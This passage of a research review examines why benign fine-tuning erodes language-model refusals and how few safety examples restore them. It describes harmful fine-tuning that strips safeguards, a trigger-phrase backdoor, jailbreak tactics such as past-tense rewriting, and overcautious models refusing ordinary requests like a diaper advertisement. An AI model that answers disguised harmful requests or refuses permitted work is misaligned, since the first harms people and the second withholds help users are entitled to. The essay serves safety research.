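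Lee and colleagues replaced the state at every position, including as the model wrote its answer. They got a quite different result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where refusals returned abruptly when they patched a layer near the middle of the network, about layer 15 to 17 of 32. The fine-tuned layers above could evidently still produce refusals when they received a state from the original model. Patching in the state from a harmless request produced almost no refusals, so the layers were responding to what the state contained.

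Lee and colleagues also damaged the model differently from the other study, by training it with LoRA on 100 harmful examples. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training. The model again lost nearly all its refusals, but patching now had to reach layer 27 or 28 to restore them. Where the damage occurs depends on which weights the training can change, so neither study identifies one place where refusal is always lost.

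### How much other knowledge survives

Guo and colleagues argue that early fine-tuning damages refusal while largely sparing knowledge. After 100 examples, the released Llama model's MMLU score had fallen from 68.64% to 55.01%. This drop is smaller than the change in refusals, but it is not small, since the model lost about 31% of its advantage over the 25% guessing rate. Qwen lost about 9% of its advantage, which fits the claim much better.

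Results on the other tests were similar. On SciQ, the accuracy of models trained for that task fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. On questions about news articles, scores fell from 46.2 to 39.8 for Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 for Qwen.

Comparing these changes with the loss of refusals can exaggerate how fragile safety is. Every harmful request in the test calls for a refusal, so a fairly small shift toward answering inside the model can make it answer nearly all of them. Knowledge questions have many different answers, so no single shift makes the model get them all wrong.

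By 5,000 examples, the models had also lost knowledge. The released Llama model scored 27.97% on MMLU, only slightly better than guessing, and Qwen lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Guo and colleagues describe this as consistent with catastrophic forgetting. The drop is surprisingly large for ordinary instruction data, which suggests that the training settings were harsh. Their learning rate was 2.5 times the one they had used for safety training.

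### LoRA as protection

With LoRA, the same data did much less damage.

| Version | Harmful answers after 100 examples, LoRA | After 5,000, LoRA | MMLU after 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.30% |
| Llama, Align-256 | 24.5% | 58.8% | 64.53% |
| Llama, Align-10k | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.17% |
| Qwen, released | 4.5% | 9.1% | 71.65% |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0.1% | 21.2% | 71.59% |
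| Qwen, Align-10k | 2.5% | 16.7% | 70.51% |

After 100 examples, both released models gave fewer harmful answers than before fine-tuning. After 5,000, this protection had weakened, especially in Llama. Du and colleagues' results suggest that more training weakens it further. Their Llama-3 model lost most of its refusals after ten passes of LoRA training on about 16,700 examples.

Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to LoRA's restriction on how the weights can change near the output. A simpler possibility is that LoRA learned less from the 100 examples. They used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods and didn't compare the methods at equal performance on the new data.

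They also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which trains all the weights but favors solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss. If sharpness causes the loss of refusals, ASAM should help preserve them. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it reduced harmful answers from 63.6% to 32.7% in the released Qwen model, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% in the released Llama model. However, ASAM reduces sharpness for the new task, which need not reduce it for refusals.

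Xue and Mirzasoleiman did the opposite, using LoRA to add refusals to R1-distilled Qwen models. A rank-1 update was enough to make the 14-billion-parameter model refuse while keeping most of its reasoning ability. Training all the weights produced changes of much higher rank, which the researchers suspect interfere with reasoning. The LoRA versions still solved mathematics, science and coding problems, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything.

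Xue and Mirzasoleiman got the best balance between safety and reasoning by changing the MLP's up-projection, the matrix that reads from the residual stream, in the middle layers. Changing the down-projection or later layers worked noticeably worse. These results don't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, who found the largest change in sharpness in the last down-projection. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's "late layers" were 25 to 40 of 48, so they never tested the last few layers alone. They were also looking for a way to add refusals without hurting reasoning, and the best place to do that may not be where fine-tuning removes them.

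Their rank-1 result also supports the earlier point that quick recovery alone doesn't prove that refusal training survived, since such a small addition worked on models that may never have had refusal training.

### Two stages of damage

Guo and colleagues explain their results in two stages. In the first few dozen steps, fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognizing harm to refusing but leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. With more training, changes accumulate throughout the model and it begins to forget more generally. This resembles the two timescales that Luo and colleagues found with their artificial grammar.

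The first stage is clear in the behavior, but there is little sign of the second in the refusals. In five of the six versions, full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples led to fewer harmful answers than fine-tuning on 100. Refusals may have reached their lowest point within the first 25 steps, or a badly damaged model may write fewer usable answers of any kind. The fall in MMLU scores therefore shows that long training can erase general knowledge, but not that it erases what the model learned from safety training.

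In the LoRA runs, harmful answers from the released Llama model rose from 2.4% after 100 examples to 44.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score stayed within about 3.5 points of the original. So refusals can decline gradually during longer training without widespread forgetting.

Lee and colleagues provide better evidence that longer training changes the kind of damage. A LoRA addition can be split into rank-1 pieces, which can be ordered by size. After short runs of harmful fine-tuning that changed only the attention modules, removing the two largest pieces restored refusals to between 76% and 100% in four models. Removing two random pieces never restored more than 26%, although the random pieces may have been smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the two largest pieces brought back 99% of the original refusals after three passes through the data but only 35% after eight.

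The damage becomes harder to undo as training continues, at least when the fine-tuning data is harmful. Longer training may have spread the same override across more parts of the model, or it may have begun to erase some of the model's ability to refuse.

### Which examples do the damage

Another explanation, the gradient-conflict explanation, is that particular examples cause the model to stop refusing. Some harmless examples push the weights in nearly the same direction as harmful ones, so training on them could overwrite safety training. If so, removing those examples should protect the model.

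Guo and colleagues tested it with two existing methods for ranking examples by conflict. They fine-tuned versions of Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples each method ranked lowest, and on 100 random examples.

| Llama version | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Align-256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Align-10k | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

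Harmful answers still rose above 50% in every case, so strong conflict isn't necessary for the collapse. Conflict does seem to affect how severe the collapse is, because selecting with the first method prevented about a third of the rise in the first two versions. For Align-10k, selecting with the second method was worse than selecting at random. Guo and colleagues write in one place that the subsets break safety to a comparable degree, which understates these differences.

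The test also can't rule out conflict altogether. The rankings are relative, so the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples may still conflict with refusal to some extent.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give another reason why low conflict might not protect a model. They propose that refusals are sensitive to only a few directions in the space of all the weights. The first training steps may avoid those directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move, so the path can bend toward them. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

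$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g$$

where g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start. The first term is movement in a straight line, and the second is the bend. If only the bend reaches the sensitive directions, movement along them grows with t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

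This derivation holds only early in training and under idealized assumptions, including that the original model's safety behavior is already optimal. Springer and colleagues measured how much of the total weight change lay along the sensitive directions, because calculating the bend itself takes too much computation for large models. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was generally higher for the datasets that made two small models more harmful, but with LoRA they found no clear relationship. The overlap depends only on where the weights ended up, so it can't show whether the path bent toward the sensitive directions or headed that way from the start.

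### A general shift toward answering

If fine-tuning raises a model's general tendency to answer, training it to answer harmless requests it would have refused should also weaken its refusals of harmful ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with LoRA. They reworded harmless requests to make the original model more likely to refuse them, and kept the ordinary harmless answers as the training targets.

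In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this training reduced refusals of the reworded requests from 34.2% to 1.9%. It also raised the average harmfulness score on AdvBench's harmful requests from 1.01 to 2.82 out of 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The other two models showed the same pattern. Training on data with no harmful content can therefore make a model refuse less, but the effect was large only when the model couldn't fit the data by learning a narrow exception.

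It is less certain that this is a general shift toward answering. The original model judged the reworded requests more harmful, and the training rewarded answering them anyway. The model may have become more inclined to answer everything, which would be override, or it may have learned to give less weight to signs of harm, which would be a damaged link. On 200 ordinary requests, it refused 3.0% before training and 3.5% afterward, so it hadn't stopped refusing altogether. But the original rate was too low to show a fall. Harmless requests that sound alarming would be a better test.

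Wang and colleagues also tried to confirm that the switch from refusing to answering was responsible. They trained the model on the same reworded requests, but with refusals as the targets, and expected it to stay safe. It refused every harmful request, but it also refused all 200 ordinary requests when every target was the same refusal, and 66.5% of them when the targets were more varied. Because it refused so many ordinary requests, they couldn't tell whether removing the switch preserved its ability to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, and they report this control as unresolved. They didn't run the matching control, which would train the model to refuse requests it normally answers. Most of their results also come from a single training run.

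Their comparison of weight changes adds little. Across all the weights they compared, the changes from harmful data were only slightly more similar to those from the reworded data than to those from ordinary data. The cosine similarities were 0.14 for reworded data and 0.11 for ordinary data with one harmful dataset, and 0.30 and 0.29 with another. The gap was somewhat larger in the 5% of weights where the reworded and ordinary runs differed most, but choosing weights that way tends to exaggerate differences.

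Lee and colleagues measured a shift inside the model more directly. They trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original model, then applied it unchanged after fine-tuning on harmful answers. It still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones (0.750 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance). But with its original cutoff, it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. The more the classifier's scores had shifted as a whole, the worse the cutoff worked. This resembles the slide described in the section on drift. The result fits override, but the fine-tuning was not benign, and the classifier tracks harm, not refusal.

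It is also unclear how much this kind of learning explains the effect of mathematics data. A chat model rarely refuses a mathematics problem, so training on these problems has few refusals to correct. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 GSM8K problems alone, only 3% of its responses to harmful requests lacked a refusal phrase. Those problems have short solutions and the training used LoRA, so the result may not apply to long chains of thought. But if reasoning training does make a model more likely to answer requests in general, it probably doesn't do so by correcting refusals of the training problems.

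## How few safety examples restore refusals

Training on harmful requests paired with refusals can repair a model that has stopped refusing. Several groups report that a handful of examples is enough, and some infer that the original refusal behavior was still in the model. That inference also requires knowing how many examples it would take to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it.

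### Ten examples, or one

Guo and colleagues repaired Llama and Qwen models that had received extra safety training before benign fine-tuning removed most of their refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples reduced harmful answers to 0% in both families. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They trained for five passes over the safety examples in batches of eight, or about 10 training steps for the small repair and 35 for the large one. The learning rate was one-fifth of the rate used in the benign fine-tuning.

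The larger repair is more surprising because full fine-tuning had already reduced the Llama models' MMLU scores almost to the level of guessing, and the repair didn't bring that knowledge back. The Llama Align-10k version's score rose only from 27.56% to 28.08%. Perhaps the ability to refuse survived the loss of general knowledge. But refusing may also be so simple that even a badly damaged model can learn it in 35 steps, in which case fast recovery would be little evidence that the ability had survived.

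Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the repair to a single example. It pairs the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal, and they trained on it for ten passes. They chose it from 256 candidates with a procedure that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harmful}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_w) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ft}} \,\|\, \pi_w) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

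Here w marks which candidates to use, π₀ is the original model, π_ft is the fine-tuned model, and π_w is the fine-tuned model after training on the chosen candidates. The first term is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original did, and the second is small when it keeps its new skill. The last term discourages choosing many examples. Because the selection uses the original model and a set of harmful requests, the repair draws on more safety information than one example contains. The choice of example may not matter much, though, since two other general refusals worked almost as well.

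The table shows harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests, as judged by a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench.

| Model | New training data | Original | After fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 23.6% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
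| | Dialogue summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 12.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| | Dialogue summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The final rate of harmful answers depends on the model and hardly at all on how far fine-tuning had raised the rate. Mistral ends between 16% and 19% whether fine-tuning had raised its rate to 29% or to 98%. The three models end in the same order in which they began, each a little below its original rate. All three should end near zero if the example simply taught models to refuse everything. A refusal about security checks contains no information about how often Mistral used to give harmful answers, so this is fairly good evidence that something from each model's earlier training survived. But three models are a small sample, and they may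 differ in how broadly they generalize from any new example.

The new skills survived too. The repair changed accuracy on GSM8K by at most 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues explain how quickly refusals return by the structure of the gradient, which gives the direction in which an example changes the weights. For one refusal, the 20 largest components of the gradient accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size. Its directions overlapped with those of the average gradient over all 256 refusals by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals therefore change the weights in much the same way, so training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

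Some of that concentration is unavoidable for any short example, because the gradient of a weight matrix for one example is a sum of rank-1 terms, one per token. A short question and answer has too few tokens for its gradient to spread over thousands of directions. Comparing the gradients of a refusal and an equally short harmless example would show whether refusal gradients are unusually concentrated.

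### Repairs to reasoning models

Huang and colleagues needed far more data to repair reasoning models, and one of their two datasets worked only partly. Each dataset has 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain, an existing dataset, has long chains of thought that consider the request before declining it. Huang and colleagues trained all the weights for five passes over the data. The table shows harmful scores on BeaverTails. The Qwen model they give as the starting point for all three models scored 16.7.

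| Model | After reasoning training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Both repairs lowered reasoning accuracy. The average score of s1.1-32B on three benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 56.3% after SafeChain and to 32.5% after DirectRefusal, below the 40.8% that Qwen scored before any reasoning training.

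SafeChain didn't return any of the models to its original score, and it didn't help LIMO-32B at all. This is some evidence against the idea that refusals are intact and need only a small push. One explanation is that SafeChain keeps the long chain of thought, in which a model can reason its way to complying. DirectRefusal replaces the chain of thought with one sentence, which leaves no room for that reasoning. Its success is therefore consistent with the idea that reasoning overrides refusals, and with Yan and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models refuse more with thinking turned off.

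But the model repaired with DirectRefusal scored 0.8, far below the original model's 16.7, so it must refuse many requests that the original answered. DirectRefusal's training questions and the test questions both come from BeaverTails, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar requests.

SafeReAct, the method in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, uses harmful prompts without any written refusals. It trains rank-16 LoRA additions to bring the model's activations on those prompts closer to the activations of a "safe" copy. The safe copy is the same model with its reasoning weights pruned, and it also receives a reminder not to generate harmful content. The training loss at step t of T is

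$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The alignment loss is the distance between the activations of the model being repaired and those of the safe copy on harmful prompts. The retention loss is the distance to the unrepaired model's activations on about 1,000 reasoning examples, and it protects the reasoning skill. Training begins with all the weight on alignment and ends with the two terms weighted equally. The researchers used prompts from HarmBench, matched activations at every fifth layer, and trained for 300 steps in batches of 16.

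In four reasoning models, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 23–45% to 1% or less, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by no more than 2 points. It also reduced the rate from 66% to 6% in a model trained on medical data and from 47% to 3% in one trained on financial data.

Because the training data contains no refusals, the models can't have learned to refuse by copying examples. That makes SafeReAct a better test than ordinary retraining of whether the ability to refuse survived fine-tuning, though the reminder still provides some outside guidance. The reminder probably contributes only modestly to the improvement, since a similar reminder on its own left two of these models far less safe than SafeReAct did. If so, most of the improvement comes from the pruned copy, and the doubts about what pruning revives apply here too.

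### Preventing the loss

Yong and Bach also needed only 50 safety examples, but they mixed them with the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B and trained the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. The safety examples came from STAR-1, a dataset of harmful requests with reasoned responses based on AI companies' usage policies. The new model, Safe-s1.1-7B, gave harmful answers to 4.9% of the StrongReject requests, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B. Its accuracy in mathematics and science did not fall.

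This is prevention, because the 50 examples went to a model that still refused, not to the damaged one. They may have kept the refusals from disappearing. Developers who plan ahead can therefore protect refusals with few examples. The result provides no evidence about whether refusals lay dormant in s1.1-7B, since a model can keep a behavior with very few examples even when relearning it would take many.

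Mixing in safety examples doesn't always preserve refusals this well. Qi and colleagues mixed at least five times as many into Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still lost some of its refusals. The STAR-1 examples include reasoning about the request, so they may be a better match for reasoning training than plain refusals are for instruction training. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in the model, the amount of new data and the test.

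*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes another kind of repair, which takes the refusal direction from the original model and writes it into some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices. The method requires no training and no editing of activations while the model runs. If this restores refusals, the later layers can still respond to the original direction. But the fine-tuned model could have lost its own version of the direction completely, since the method supplies one from the original model.

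### The relearning argument

The argument from fast recovery to surviving refusals has several steps:

1. Benign fine-tuning made the model stop refusing.
2. A small number of safety examples made it refuse again.
3. A comparable model that had never learned to refuse would need many more examples.
4. So the fine-tuned model kept something from its earlier safety training.
5. What it kept is the original refusal behavior, including the link from recognizing harm to refusing.

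There is plenty of evidence for the first two claims, but Guo and colleagues infer the fourth from their repairs without testing the third.

Psychologists measure memory with a comparison like the one in the third claim, by how much less practice a person needs to relearn something. For a model, relearning savings can be written as

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{repair}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

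Savings are the percentage by which the damaged model needs fewer examples to return to a chosen refusal level than a comparable model needs to reach it for the first time. If the damaged model needs 10 examples and the comparable model needs 12, savings are only 17%, and the damaged model has hardly any advantage. If the comparable model needs 200, savings are 95%, which would be hard to explain unless some of the safety training had survived.

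If one safety example is enough to restore a model's refusals, counting examples can't show whether another model recovers more easily, because no model can need fewer than one. Researchers would then have to count training steps or measure refusals after each step.

The chosen level should also require the model to answer harmless requests, including ones that sound alarming, while refusing harmful ones. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would count as a success. Refusing everything is probably quick to teach from scratch, which would make the denominator low and hide real savings.

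The theory in *Safety at One Shot* also predicts fast learning without relying on earlier safety training. It assumes that the loss on the safety data curves steeply in only a few directions, and that the gradient stays large until the loss is close to its minimum. Under those assumptions, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the lowest possible loss is of order

$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log\frac{L_0 - L^*}{\varepsilon}$$

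Here r is roughly the number of steep directions, ℓ is an upper limit on their steepness, μ measures how strongly the gradient pulls toward the minimum, L₀ is the starting loss, and L* is the lowest possible loss. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the finding that repairs of 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models all converged within ten passes.

Earlier safety training could help by lowering L₀, but L₀ is inside a logarithm, so even a much lower value may save only a few steps. The training could also change r, ℓ or μ, though the theory doesn't predict such changes. The bound applies to the loss on the safety examples themselves, and fitting one refusal is much easier than refusing hundreds of other requests.

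### Looking for a model that never learned to refuse

A good comparison model would have the same pretraining and the same benign fine-tuning as the damaged model, but no safety training in between. Matching the pretraining matters because some base models already refuse many harmful requests. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), models pretrained with regular safety reflections had attack success rates of 2.92% and 1.01% on one test before any supervised fine-tuning, compared with 9.89% for a model pretrained without the reflections.

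None of the repair experiments above includes such a matched model, but three of the studies offer rough substitutes.

SafeReAct allows a comparison because it repaired both R1-distilled models, which may never have had safety training, and OpenThinker-7B, whose starting model did. On JailbreakBench, 300 steps of the same training cut harmful responses from 45% to 1% for the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model and from 43% to 0% for OpenThinker-7B. If the R1-distilled model had no safety training to reactivate, the method worked just as well without it. But both models ended close to zero, so a difference could only have shown up earlier in training, and the R1-distilled model is a doubtful control because it may have had safety training after all.

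The results from Huang and colleagues point the other way. The R1-distilled model had the highest harmful score of the three after either repair, although reasoning training had damaged s1.1-32B more. This would fit savings if only the other two models had started with safety training. However, Huang and colleagues say that all three came from the same safety-trained Qwen model, and their reasoning training also differed greatly. SafeChain may also have changed the R1-distilled model less because its responses came from a DeepSeek R1 model and may already have resembled what the R1-distilled model writes.

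In a side experiment, Yong and Bach trained a Llama model on the same reasoning data, with and without the 50 safety examples. Adding the examples cut harmful answers from 81.7% to 8.1%, nearly as low as in the Qwen model. They call the starting model "Llama-3-8b", which is the name of the base version, but they also describe the result as restoring safety alignment, which suggests the Instruct version. If it was the base version, 50 examples were enough to teach refusals to a model that had never had safety training, and repairs with 10 to 50 examples look much less remarkable. If it was the Instruct version, the experiment is a second case of safety examples preventing the loss of refusals.

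So the third step of the relearning argument remains uncertain. There is stronger evidence that refusal behavior survives fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on how fast the models learned: Llama, Mistral and Qwen each returned to roughly their own starting refusal rates after training on the same single refusal. Training a base model on that refusal would still be a valuable comparison, because it would show what rate a model reaches when it has no earlier rate to return to.

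### Harms that the examples left out

If fine-tuning has only overridden refusal, a few safety examples should restore refusals even for harms they don't mention, and there is good evidence that they do. Zhang and colleagues repaired models with a single refusal about security checks, and it reduced harmful answers across HEx-PHI, which covers many kinds of harm. It also worked on models they had trained to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present. Although the repair example didn't contain the trigger, harmful answers to requests with the trigger fell from 92.7% in both models to 0.0% in Llama and 10.6% in Qwen.

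The subject of the safety example makes some difference. Zhang and colleagues tried refusals from different categories on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that gave harmful answers to 95.2% of the requests.

| Subject of the one refusal | Harmful answers afterward |
|---|---|
| General, three versions | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Hate and violence | 12.4% |
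| Personal financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Even the refusal about malware prevented most harmful answers. The rates combine all kinds of harm, so we can't tell whether the remaining harmful answers were mostly about subjects very different from the example's. The refusals also differ in wording, which may matter as much as the subject.

Safe-s1.1-7B refuses disguised harmful requests less reliably than plain ones. Yong and Bach tested it on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that use many tactics to get around refusals, and it gave harmful answers to 19.7% of them. Rewriting the StrongReject requests in the past tense raised its rate of harmful answers from 4.9% to 16.8%. More safety data of the same kind might not help much. The Llama version trained with the 50 safety examples gave harmful answers to 24.6% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on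 the full STAR-1 set of 1,000. Yong and Bach conclude that the training data needs disguised requests as well as plain ones.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Broad coverage is only impressive if the repaired model still answers harmless questions. SafeReAct provides the best check, counting refusal phrases in responses to harmless XSTest questions, many of which sound alarming. By that count, the models refused 2% to 3% of the questions before the repair and 3% to 4% afterward, so they had evidently not learned to refuse whatever sounds dangerous.

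The evidence is less direct for the one-example repair. The models kept their skills in mathematics, database queries and summarizing, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on a test of general conversation barely changed, but the requests in these tests look nothing like harmful ones. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues edited the weights directly along the main directions of the refusal's gradient. Too small an edit left the model unsafe, while an edit more than about 1.2 times the standard strength made it refuse ordinary requests. A repair therefore needs testing on both harmful and ordinary requests.

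Guo and colleagues tested repaired models on knowledge questions but not on harmless requests that sound harmful. Most scores held steady, except on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. There, the repair after full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy by 10.6 points in the Llama Align-10k version and 13.0 points in the Qwen one. The repair may have pushed these models toward answering "no", though the Align-256 versions showed no such drop.

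Refusals can go wrong in ways that none of these scores would detect. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a model, SafeLM, that refused to plan a diaper advertisement because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products. It also rejected a Shakespearean style as inappropriate for a trip to Japan. Both are ordinary requests from Alpaca that the model should answer.

### Excuses that no longer work

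A repaired or protected model can also give a safe response after odd reasoning. For example, about 37% of the safe responses from Safe-s1.1-7B, described earlier, still had excuses for helping in their chain of thought.

After training on the safety examples, the model still made the excuses that came with reasoning training, but its tendency to refuse was now strong enough that it usually refused anyway. Refusal now seems to override the excuses, rather than the other way around. The fix may be fragile, because a more persuasive excuse could lead the model to comply again. Yong and Bach don't report whether the responses with excuses are the ones that switch to compliance when a user disguises the request, which would test this directly.

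### Further fine-tuning

A repair also has to last through later fine-tuning, since developers often fine-tune the same model more than once. About 10,000 refusals didn't protect the Llama Align-10k version from 100 Alpaca examples, so ten more probably wouldn't make it much more resistant.

Researchers could test this by repeating the same benign fine-tuning on a repaired model and measuring refusals every few steps. If the model lost its refusals faster than the first time, the repair would have restored the behavior without restoring everything that had supported it. The original and repaired models could give identical answers on every safety benchmark before that second round of training.
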